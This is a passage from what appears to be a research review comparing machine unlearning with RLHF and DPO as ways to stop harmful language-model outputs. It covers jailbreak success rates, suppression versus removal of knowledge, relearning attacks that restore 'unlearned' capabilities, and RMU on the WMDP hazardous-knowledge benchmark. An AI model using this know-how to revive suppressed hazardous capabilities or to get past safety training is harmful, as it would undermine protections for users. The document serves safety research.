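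### Is stopping harm the first priority?

Accepting nonsensical replies to stop harmful ones is sensible if a deployed model is giving out dangerous instructions and somebody has to stop it that day.

However, this priority is a reason to choose unlearning only if the alternatives fail to stop the harm. When Yao and colleagues tried RLHF on OPT-1.3B, the harmful rate on unseen prompts fell from 53% to 7.5%, and the model still wrote varied replies. A developer who cares only about harm could choose either method, and would have no reason to prefer unlearning, which gives worse answers.

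Yao and colleagues put stopping harm first because, they argue, one bad answer among hundreds can lose a user's trust. That is a demanding standard, and a model that still gives harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests does not meet it. Jailbreaks matter even more by this standard, since one working prompt can spread to many users.

How much a missing answer matters depends on the task. Yao and colleagues also applied their method to hallucination, on the principle that no answer is better than a wrong one. The method reduced Llama 2's rate of false answers from 45.5% to 8.5% on misleading questions it had not seen in training. But more than 80% of the text it then produced was a single repeated character, which doesn't give someone who asks a misleading question the explanation they need of what is wrong with it.

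Feng and colleagues, who also want unlearning to serve as alignment, concluded that learning what to generate is "equally critical". When they added good answers to U2A's training on Llama 3.1, results on UltraFeedback improved steadily. With gradient ascent as the unlearning loss, the reward rose from 1.11 without good answers to 2.35 at a proportion of 60%. The length-controlled win rate, the share of replies that a judge prefers to a baseline model's after adjusting for length, rose from 24.8% to 30.5%. These gains require the developer to pay for good answers, an expense that unlearning alone avoids.

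### Direct requests: the comparison with RLHF

The claim that unlearning achieves better alignment than RLHF comes from the same OPT-1.3B experiment as the 2% figure. In the supervised fine-tuning row, training stopped after the first stage of RLHF. Higher values are better for both diversity and reward.

| Training | Harmful rate, forget-set prompts | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, unseen prompts | Reward, ordinary prompts |
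|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Plain ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Ascent and fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

Each harmful rate is based on 200 prompts. On unseen prompts, RLHF and ascent with mismatch did nearly the same, with 15 and 14 harmful answers. The difference on forget-set prompts, 8 against 12, could also easily be due to chance. Plain ascent produced 6 harmful answers on unseen prompts, compared with 15 for RLHF. If those two methods were equally safe, a gap at least that large would have about a 7% probability under a standard significance test. Plain ascent also replied mostly with whitespace, which counts as harmless.

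The test again measured harm with the moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that here also supplied the training data for RLHF. It included no jailbreaks. It gives decent evidence for the narrower claim that, on a small model facing direct requests much like those in training, ascent with a fixed refusal was about as safe as RLHF and took far less time. However, that version of ascent also trains the model on a good answer, the refusal.

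### A test against DPO and PPO

Feng and colleagues used larger chat models, but first fine-tuned them on a mixture of good and harmful answers and then unlearned 65% of the harmful ones. Unlearning therefore had to reverse something the models had only just learned, which is probably easier than changing behavior learned from text scattered across the web.

The next table gives the results on SafeRLHF. The paper reports four versions of the attack success rate. In the table, "no refusal" is the version based on a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and "harmful answer" is the version the paper calls ASR-Answer.

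| Training | Llama 2: reward | No refusal | Harmful answer | Llama 3.1: reward | No refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −20.4 | 93% | 84% | −19.8 | 97% | 85% |
| Retrained without forget set | −18.2 | 87% | 60% | −17.9 | 96% | 74% |
| Ascent on all examples | −19.1 | 94% | 79% | −18.0 | 98% | 83% |
| Ascent with U2A | −16.0 | 75% | 11% | −7.6 | 25% | 16% |
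| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | 95% | 83% | −13.8 | 78% | 70% |
| DPO | −8.1 | 17% | 0% | −7.2 | 14% | 0% |
| PPO | −8.2 | 9% | 0% | −8.6 | 34% | 3% |

Plain gradient ascent on the whole forget set barely helped. Selecting and weighting the examples helped a lot, but DPO still had a better reward and fewer harmful answers than every unlearning method on both models. After ascent with U2A, Llama 2 rarely gave a harmful answer, yet three quarters of its replies contained no refusal phrase. That would fit a model that often neither refuses nor answers, like the models in the 2023 experiments.

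The retrained reference model in these experiments still gave harmful answers in 60% and 74% of cases, because its training data still contained the harmful answers outside the forget set. A model that matched it perfectly would count as correctly unlearned but still be dangerous. U2A reached a lower rate only by moving away from that reference, which supports the view of Yoon and colleagues that stopping harmful answers is a different goal from undoing the influence of data.

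Unlearning did better on UltraFeedback, which concerns general helpfulness. Ascent with U2A gave Llama 3.1 a reward of 1.11, against −0.28 for DPO. Its win rate was 24.8%. DPO's was 25.3% in one of the paper's tables and 29.3% in another. On Llama 2, U2A had a higher win rate than DPO, 20.1% against 16.6%, but a slightly worse reward.

A method meant to stop harm with fewer resources competed best on helpfulness and worst on harm, nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the case for unlearning. Feng and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers in UltraFeedback are cleaner and more consistent than those in SafeRLHF. The larger forget set may have helped too, since U2A could choose from 27,351 rejected answers, while DPO trained on 12,227 pairs.

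### Jailbreaks: unlearning against DPO

*Exclusive Unlearning* used 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF for each unlearning method and 40,000 preference pairs from the same dataset for DPO. All the methods also used 40,000 medical examples, since the aim was a safe model for a particular field. The main test had 2,000 prompts, made by combining 100 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates.

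The table shows the percentage of these jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer. SKU is the 2024 method that subtracts a harmful task vector, and Eraser is the 2024 method that adds random text around each request. The paper adapted both to its own setting.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical examples only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
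| DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| Eraser | 17.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 45.1 |
| SKU | 11.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Retain-only method | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Without jailbreaks, gradient ascent brought the rate on harmful questions down to 0% on all four models, and DPO brought it down to between 0% and 2%. Testing only these direct requests would have made ascent look perfectly safe. With jailbreaks, ascent did worse than DPO on every model, although the gap on the small OLMo is less than two points and could be due to chance.

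A second experiment, which used a mathematical retain set instead of a medical one, complicates this picture. Ascent left jailbreak rates of 0.6% on the small Llama and 0.0% on the small OLMo, against 16.3% and 19.6% for DPO. On the larger Llama, DPO did slightly better, at 8.7% against 10.7%. With the medical retain set, 21% of jailbreaks had succeeded on the small Llama after ascent, and a developer could hardly have predicted that changing the retain set would make such a difference.

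SKU was the steadiest method that trained on harmful answers. Its rates stayed between 6% and 12% in all seven of these comparisons, and it beat DPO in five of them. But medical skills were weaker with SKU, which scored below DPO at summarizing patients' questions on all four models. Eraser's rates ranged from 0% to over 45%. These results give some support to the claim that training only on harmful answers can match DPO on safety, but only for some methods and not for gradient ascent in general.

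Several features of the experiment limit what it can say about replacing preference alignment:

- **The models were already aligned.** All four were instruction-tuned models that gave harmful answers to at most 7% of the direct questions before the experiment began. The methods added to earlier safety training and did not stand in for it.
- **The domain training did damage of its own.** Training on medical examples alone raised the jailbreak rate on three of the four models. The final rates therefore reflect both how well a method defends the model and how well it withstands this damage.
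- **A filter changed some of the outputs.** When a model's next-token probabilities were close to uniform, the researchers counted the prompt as forgotten and substituted "I can't answer the instruction." They did this for gradient ascent, Eraser and their own method, whose raw output on such prompts was mostly gibberish.
- **DPO may have had an unfavorable setting.** The paper chose a $\beta$ of 0.3, the highest value it tried, because this preserved medical skills. In the Safe Unlearning experiments, which supplied the jailbreak templates, DPO resisted jailbreaks much better with a small $\beta$ than with a larger one.

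Gradient ascent may also have been at a disadvantage, because its loss, as printed, covers the whole text of each harmful example. Yao and colleagues found it much more effective to compute the loss on the response alone.

### Forgetting everything else

The retain-only method in the last row of the table is the one that *Exclusive Unlearning* proposes. It needs no harmful examples. The model writes random text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

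$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta\,\|\,p_u\big] - T\log V$$

Here $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The last term is constant for a fixed length, so lowering the loss moves the model's predictions closer to uniform. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one has a minimum, which the model reaches when its predictions are uniform. Ordinary training on medical or mathematical examples takes place at the same time and preserves the model's ability in that one domain.

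The models became nearly completely safe but lost nearly all their general ability. After training for medicine, the larger OLMo's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%. Its score on MMLU, which has four options per question, fell from 44% to 23%, about chance. The protection was also fragile. After further training on only 400 ordinary instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%, and the paper acknowledges that harmful capabilities "are suppressed rather than fully erased".

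A hospital that needs a model only for medical questions, and never trains it further, might accept these limitations. But this unlearning method is no substitute for preference alignment in a general assistant, because it removes most of what makes the assistant useful.

### Where the two approaches become the same

How unlearning compares with alignment also depends on how the two are defined. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts refusal training and DPO as unlearning. It divides methods into untargeted unlearning, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which doesn't specify the model's new response, and targeted unlearning, which trains the model to give a particular response such as "I don't know". The paper calls targeted unlearning more user-friendly and includes safety alignment in its experiments.

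Zhong and colleagues modify the optimizer, the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight updates. Common optimizers keep a running average of past gradients. If training alternates between forgetting and retaining, a single average mixes the two goals, while two separate averages lose whatever the goals have in common. DualOptim+ keeps one shared average and adds a correction for each goal. It behaves like a single optimizer when the two gradients agree, because the corrections shrink to zero, and like two optimizers when the gradients oppose each other in the right proportion, because the shared part vanishes. The method works the same way whether the forget loss is gradient ascent or training on refusals, and Zhong and colleagues suggest using it for alignment in general.

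The mathematics of the losses shows how close the two approaches are. Take a harmful prompt $x$ with a harmful response $y_f$ and a refusal $y_r$. Leaving out the retain loss, gradient ascent with a fixed refusal moves the weights in the direction

$$\lambda_2\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \lambda_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)$$

DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful response as the rejected one, moves them in the direction

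$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)\big]$$

where $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far the refusal has gained on the harmful response since training began. At the start $z$ is zero. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal, the two methods therefore take their first step in exactly the same direction. After that, DPO eases off as $z$ grows, while gradient ascent keeps pushing the harmful response down.

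The fixed-refusal variant that Yao and colleagues presented as an extension of unlearning is close to DPO without the weighting. Deleting the preferred answer from DPO gives NPO. Feng and colleagues list DPO in their appendix as an unlearning method, with "refuse to answer" as the preferred response, but in their experiments they use it as one of the alignment baselines for unlearning.

Unlearning still differs from preference alignment when it trains on harmful answers without any good answers, as in plain gradient ascent, NPO and SKU. For harmful prompts, this removes only the need for refusals, which a developer can get from an existing model or write once and reuse.

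## Why training on harmful pairs tends to suppress rather than remove

A model that stops giving harmful answers may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. Ordinary prompts get harmless answers in both cases, so researchers test for the difference by rewording the prompts, training the model a little further, or inspecting its internal representations.

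### How to tell suppression from removal

Rewording questions is the easiest test. A model that fails a question in English but answers it in French still has the information. If it fails every version, it may have lost the information, but nobody can try every version. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, which pushes a model's activations towards a random vector. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks but not ones written by people. Many papers don't run such tests. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

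In the second kind of test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and then ask again about the information it was trained to forget. Information that comes back quickly was probably there all along, because learning it from scratch would take longer. But researchers usually don't know how much longer, so the number of training steps can't show whether the model recovered the information or learned it again. The model may also relearn the answers if the new training data contain them.

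Deeb and Roger designed their test around these two problems. They take facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and train the model to unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune it on most of the facts and test it on the rest. If unlearning had removed all the facts, this fine-tuning wouldn't improve accuracy on the held-out ones, so any that come back must still have been in the weights.

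They also define removal exactly, for facts that nobody could guess. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and not in 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct year, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. In other words, if the correct year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a rough estimate of this quantity.

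Researchers often inspect a model's internals with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activations, but a probe can miss a lot. Probes on RMU models have low accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract the answers. Deeb and Roger argue that a probe can detect what is in the activations but isn't powerful enough to detect everything in the weights.

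All three kinds of test can show that a model still has the information, but none can prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger say this of their own method. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Three levels of forgetting

The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* replaces the two outcomes with three levels and matches each to the kind of attacker it would stop.

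| Level | What changes | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral suppression | The model stops producing the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. The knowledge may still be in the weights. | Works against people who can only send prompts and don't search hard for a way around. |
| Representation-level attenuation | The influence of the forget set on the model's internal representations is weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. | Makes recovery more expensive for people who know the model's architecture or know that it went through unlearning. |
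| True forgetting | The model matches one trained from scratch without the forget set, in its outputs and its representations. | Works against everyone, including people who have the weights. |

The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the level of behavioral suppression. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting.

The middle level is useful because weakening a representation is a real change, even if the information survives. But the definition of true forgetting fits harmful pairs badly. These pairs often come from outside the training data, in which case retraining without them would produce the original model again, with its harmful behavior, and "true forgetting" would mean changing nothing. A definition based on how much training it takes to bring the behavior back avoids this problem.

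### An explanation in five steps

Why would training on harmful pairs lead to suppression? The usual reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The loss constrains only the listed responses to the listed prompts.
2. Many settings of the weights satisfy it, including some that keep the information.
3. The retain loss favors settings close to the original one.
4. Recognizing a harmful prompt and diverting the answer takes only a small change to the weights.
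5. Training therefore tends to produce a diversion, and the information stays.

The evidence for these steps comes from several papers, some of which studied methods other than gradient ascent on harmful pairs. The step about the retain loss has the weakest support.

### What the loss constrains

The forget loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the responses in the forget set, which are a tiny sample of the possible harmful answers. NPO has the same limitation. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, the probability NPO takes away from one response goes to paraphrases with the same content. A model can therefore do well on the loss and still give the same harmful answer in other words.

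The strongest objection is the ripple effect: unlearning a hundred harmful answers also protected models on topics that the forget set never mentioned. The first step of the argument therefore describes the loss correctly but understates the effect of training.

The ripple effect can't show that the information is gone, though, because the models may only have learned to avoid a category of answers.

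### A model that hides facts on purpose

Deeb and Roger proved that the second step is possible. They invented people with random birthdays and taught a model the birthdays while keeping the later half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to be stored in the earlier half. Then they made the model unlearn some of the birthdays while allowing only the later half to change.

Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the other birthdays was still 82%. All the facts were still in the model, though these scores alone might suggest it had forgotten the unlearned ones. Unlearning had not touched the layers that held the facts, and further training quickly brought accuracy back up to 83%.

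This proves only that a model can score well on the forget set while keeping all the information. The researchers forced that outcome by choosing which layers could change. Weights that lack the information would score just as well, so something other than the score must explain why ordinary training would produce weights that keep it.

### The retain loss is probably not to blame

One candidate is the retain loss. Versions that penalize the distance between the new weights and the old ones favor small changes by definition.

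The more common retain losses work differently. A KL penalty compares two models' outputs on ordinary prompts, so in principle the weights could change a lot while those outputs stay the same.

Deeb and Roger also tested directly whether the retain loss protects the information, by varying its strength. If it did, weakening it should have let unlearning remove more. In one series, they used RMU to unlearn the years of twentieth-century events. At the strongest unlearning setting, the model's accuracy on questions it was supposed to keep answering correctly fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Further training still brought the years back. Even without any retain loss, the forgotten facts often returned.

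This step of the argument would be better without the retain loss. Unlearning starts from the original weights and usually consists of a short run of small updates, so the weights are likely to end up near where they began, whatever else the loss contains. Nearby weights that divert the answer are then easier to reach than distant weights that lack the information. This is plausible, but it depends on whether diverting the answer takes only a small change to the weights.

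### How little DPO changes

The best-known evidence on that point comes from preference alignment. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model, before and after DPO made it less toxic.

Each layer of the model contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's internal state $h$:

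$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(h\cdot k_i)$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $k_i$ are part of the weights, and $f$ is a simple fixed function. Adding $v_i$ to the state makes certain words more likely. The model scales $v_i$ by $m_i$, which depends on how well the current state matches $k_i$.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments from GPT-2's internal state with 94% accuracy. They then searched the weights for vectors $v_i$ that point in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely, and subtracting one from the model's state made its output less toxic.

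For DPO, they generated 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of sentences from Wikipedia, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the weights hardly changed, and the toxic vectors were still intact. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, where 1 means the same direction.

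DPO changed how strongly the model used the toxic vectors. Tiny shifts in many earlier layers together moved the model's internal state away from the region where these vectors become active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. They confirmed this by bringing the toxicity back to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency.

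### The correction

Part of this account was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee also co-wrote, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models.

They took each original model and set the activations of its toxic neurons (the units that control the toxic vectors) to the values they had after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these activations, this change alone should have made the model about as harmless as DPO did, but it fell far short. The next table shows the results for the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each model. The toxicity scores are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different classifier.

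| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop due to toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the drop came from small shifts across all the neurons in these blocks. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them pushed the model's state less in the toxic direction, and the others pushed it more. The two effects largely canceled, leaving a net reduction. Copying only the shifts that reduced the toxic push into the original models lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and considerably more on GPT-2 and Mistral.

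The correction concerns where the change happens. The change itself is still small, since the vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four models. If anything, an effect spread this thinly makes the earlier conclusion more worrying. Yang, Sondej and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. However, they measure toxicity along a single direction. In a first check on GPT-2, several directions seemed to represent different kinds of toxicity, and most vectors did not align consistently with all of them.

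### What carries over to unlearning

Both papers studied DPO, and neither tested gradient ascent or NPO. They show that a very small change in the weights can greatly change behavior while leaving the parts that produce toxic text in place. This is not specific to DPO, and the losses of NPO and of gradient ascent with a fixed refusal are closely related to DPO's.

The size of the change is less likely to carry over. Both groups suspect that DPO changes the weights so little because it penalizes drifting away from the original model. Gradient ascent's updates don't shrink as training continues, so it can move the weights much further, and its blank and garbled answers suggest that it disrupts the model more than DPO does. But damaging a model doesn't necessarily remove what it learned. The RMU model whose accuracy fell to guessing level still recovered the forgotten years.

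Some evidence on unlearning itself comes from experiments by Łucki and colleagues, described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Across the methods they tested, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning. In one case, accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, returned to 64.7% without any change to the weights, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. So a small change can be enough for unlearning too, although here it was concentrated in a few weights, while the effect of DPO was spread thinly over the whole network.

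### Forgetting how the answer begins

A diversion does not require the model to recognize anything as complex as harm. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that a model can stop giving an answer because it has unlearned the sentence that usually contains it.

They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, with a Llama 2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 of them. They then made the model unlearn ten of the authors using gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Many of the questions asked for the full name of an author born in a certain place on a certain date. The answers also followed a pattern, beginning with something like "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeating the place and date, and ending with the name.

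Unlearning raised the loss on the template that opens the answer more than on the name, and the gap grew as training continued. When given the template, the unlearned model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time, so it had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. This makes sense because all the name questions in the forget set train against the same template, while each name appears in only a few examples.

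The same imbalance affected what further training brought back. Training on questions that asked for other authors' names revived the forgotten names, even though the questions contained none of the forgotten names. Other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, did much less, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent they brought back nothing. An earlier benchmark paper had concluded that related topics matter most, but it trained for more steps on the related texts. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps, most of that advantage disappeared. In a Harry Potter experiment, even Latin filler text revived forgotten answers about as well as text about the books.

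After Safe Unlearning, models gave no harmful answers even in the prefilling test, so the diversion must reach further into the answer than the opening line, which tends to be similar across harmful answers.

The paper's own results raise the most serious objection. When GPT-4o rewrote the name questions in many different ways before unlearning, gradient ascent affected the names and the template about equally. With the template supplied, the unlearned model gave the forgotten name 30% of the time after 25 steps and never after that. Questions about other authors no longer revived the names after 50 or more steps of unlearning. Unlearning with the rewritten questions also did less damage to the model's answers about authors it was meant to remember. Their overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

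Much of the suppression in this case therefore came from a repetitive forget set rather than from gradient ascent itself. Collections of harmful pairs are usually more varied than TOFU's name questions, so they may suffer less from this problem. The result still doesn't show that the names were removed, since they might reappear under a test that nobody ran. The model had also learned them in a short round of fine-tuning, which may leave weaker traces than pretraining does.

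Yoon, Hong and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training. Models trained to refuse the name questions, either through DPO or by imitating answers such as "I don't know", stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But they also recovered the names almost completely within a few steps of further training, while the gradient ascent and NPO models consistently recovered less. Studies of DPO and toxicity therefore probably make unlearning look shallower than it is. However, these experiments tested facts about authors, and toxicity may not behave the same way.

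### Methods aimed at knowledge also suppress

If suppression happened only because training on harmful pairs targets a behavior, methods meant to erase knowledge should do better. Mostly they don't.

Deeb and Roger ran their test on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. They used the years of historical events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They considered only runs in which accuracy on the knowledge to keep had fallen by no more than 5%. For each, they calculated

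$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after further training}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing on four-option questions already gives a score of about 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. The unlearned model would still have recovered about 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

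The exception was a set of random birthdays that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same further training, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a rate below 35% means that almost none were recovered. These two methods may have removed the birthdays, or hidden them too well for this test to detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They warn that experiments on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

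That warning applies to TOFU, but TOFU's names did come back in the experiments on templates. Wording may explain the difference. Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays as plain sentences and then used multiple-choice questions for the further training, so this training never restored the sentence patterns that unlearning had suppressed. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the facts from pretraining came back despite the same mismatch, so when the model learned a fact probably matters too.

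Some researchers report achieving removal. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) look for the pattern of activations linked to a particular person or thing, dampen it, and then train the model to behave the same way without the dampening. They measure how often the model still mentions the name and how much probability it assigns to the name in the first few steps of an answer. They call the result "true erasure" if both numbers are low and obfuscation if only the probability is high.

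Mahmood and colleagues classified four of their nine models as true erasure, three as obfuscation and two as unstable. They claim in the abstract that standard models such as Llama and Mistral achieve true erasure regardless of size, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama is among the cases of obfuscation. The labels also deserve less weight than they suggest, because a low probability for a name at the start of an answer describes only the output. In the template experiments, a name that seemed unlikely could still appear once the right words came before it. Mahmood and colleagues call their categories a descriptive heuristic, and they do not consider whether the knowledge returns after further training when assigning them.

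Targeting a behavior is therefore not the only cause of suppression, and probably not the main one. Methods for both kinds of target briefly retrain a finished model and reward it for changes in its outputs or activations on a sample of text. None of the losses measures whether the information is still in the weights. But developers have less reason to check whether it is when the target is a behavior.

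### What would it mean to remove toxicity?

Removing a fact has a clear meaning because the fact could have been different. The World Health Organization could have been founded in another year, for example, and one can ask whether the weights depend on the actual year. An insult has no correct value that could have been different, so this definition doesn't apply to it. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't work for insults either, because it needs separate facts that don't help in guessing one another. They say the test does not cover capabilities such as programming, and rudeness is more like a capability than a set of separate facts.

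Several of the vectors that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 promote words that respectable writing needs. One makes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense" more likely, and another "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". Deleting these vectors might leave the model struggling to write a harsh book review or summarize a parliamentary debate. Deletion looks even less practical in the larger models, where toxicity depends on small contributions from a huge number of neurons.

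A further problem is that a model may need to keep recognizing insults, for instance to moderate a forum. In GPT-2, Lee and colleagues used the direction that identifies toxic comments to find the vectors that help produce toxic text, so the two abilities appear to be closely related inside the model. Nobody has shown that they are inseparable, but a model that can recognize insults and write fluent sentences already has most of what it needs to write insults.

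This also makes further training a poor test of removal for toxicity. An unlearned model might start insulting people again after training on a hundred examples. If a fact about a toxin returned that quickly, it would suggest that the model had never lost it. But a polite model that had never produced an insult might learn to do so just as quickly, because the words and grammar are ordinary and only their use is new. Interpreting the result therefore requires giving the same hundred examples to a model trained on text without abuse. If both models learn to insult at the same speed, the behavior had been removed, as measured by the training needed to restore it, even though little training was needed.

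## Matching the method to the target

Insults and facts about toxins differ enough that a training objective might work on one and fail on the other. The most direct test of this applied RMU, a well-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, to toxic language.

### RMU and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and the test researchers usually judge it by. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions about building weapons would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as the components of a cyberweapon. They also held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. A 7-billion-parameter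 model scored about as well on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the published questions are a reasonable proxy.

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and ignores its outputs. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token $t$. Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is

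$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2\right]$$

where $c$ is a number that sets the target's size. The loss is zero when every token of hazardous text produces the same meaningless vector. Li and colleagues make this vector large because later layers seem to have trouble processing activations of unusual size. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model, whose weights are $\theta_o$:

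$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_o}(t)\big\|^2\right]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ and changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

The forget set contains biology papers and relevant documents from GitHub, but no WMDP questions. The retain set is Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, since similar text could reteach the model some of the hazardous material.

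They compared RMU with several other methods, including the gradient-ascent method that Yao and colleagues designed to unlearn harmful behavior. The first three scores in the table are percentages, and guessing would give 25. MT-Bench scores measure conversation on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Training | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
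| | Yao and colleagues' method | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | None | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| | RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |

The method designed to unlearn harmful behavior barely reduced hazardous knowledge, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. RMU brought scores on hazardous-knowledge questions close to chance with little loss of general ability.

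A score that close to 25% may be too low to reflect ignorance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore score well above 25% if it was good at taking tests. RMU's 31% looks more like the result of a model that stops working properly when hazardous text appears. In support of this, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* which found that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the activations once the model detects a hazardous context.

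Li and colleagues found some evidence of a deeper change besides the low accuracy of linear probes. On two test prompts, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. But they concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, which fits the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found.

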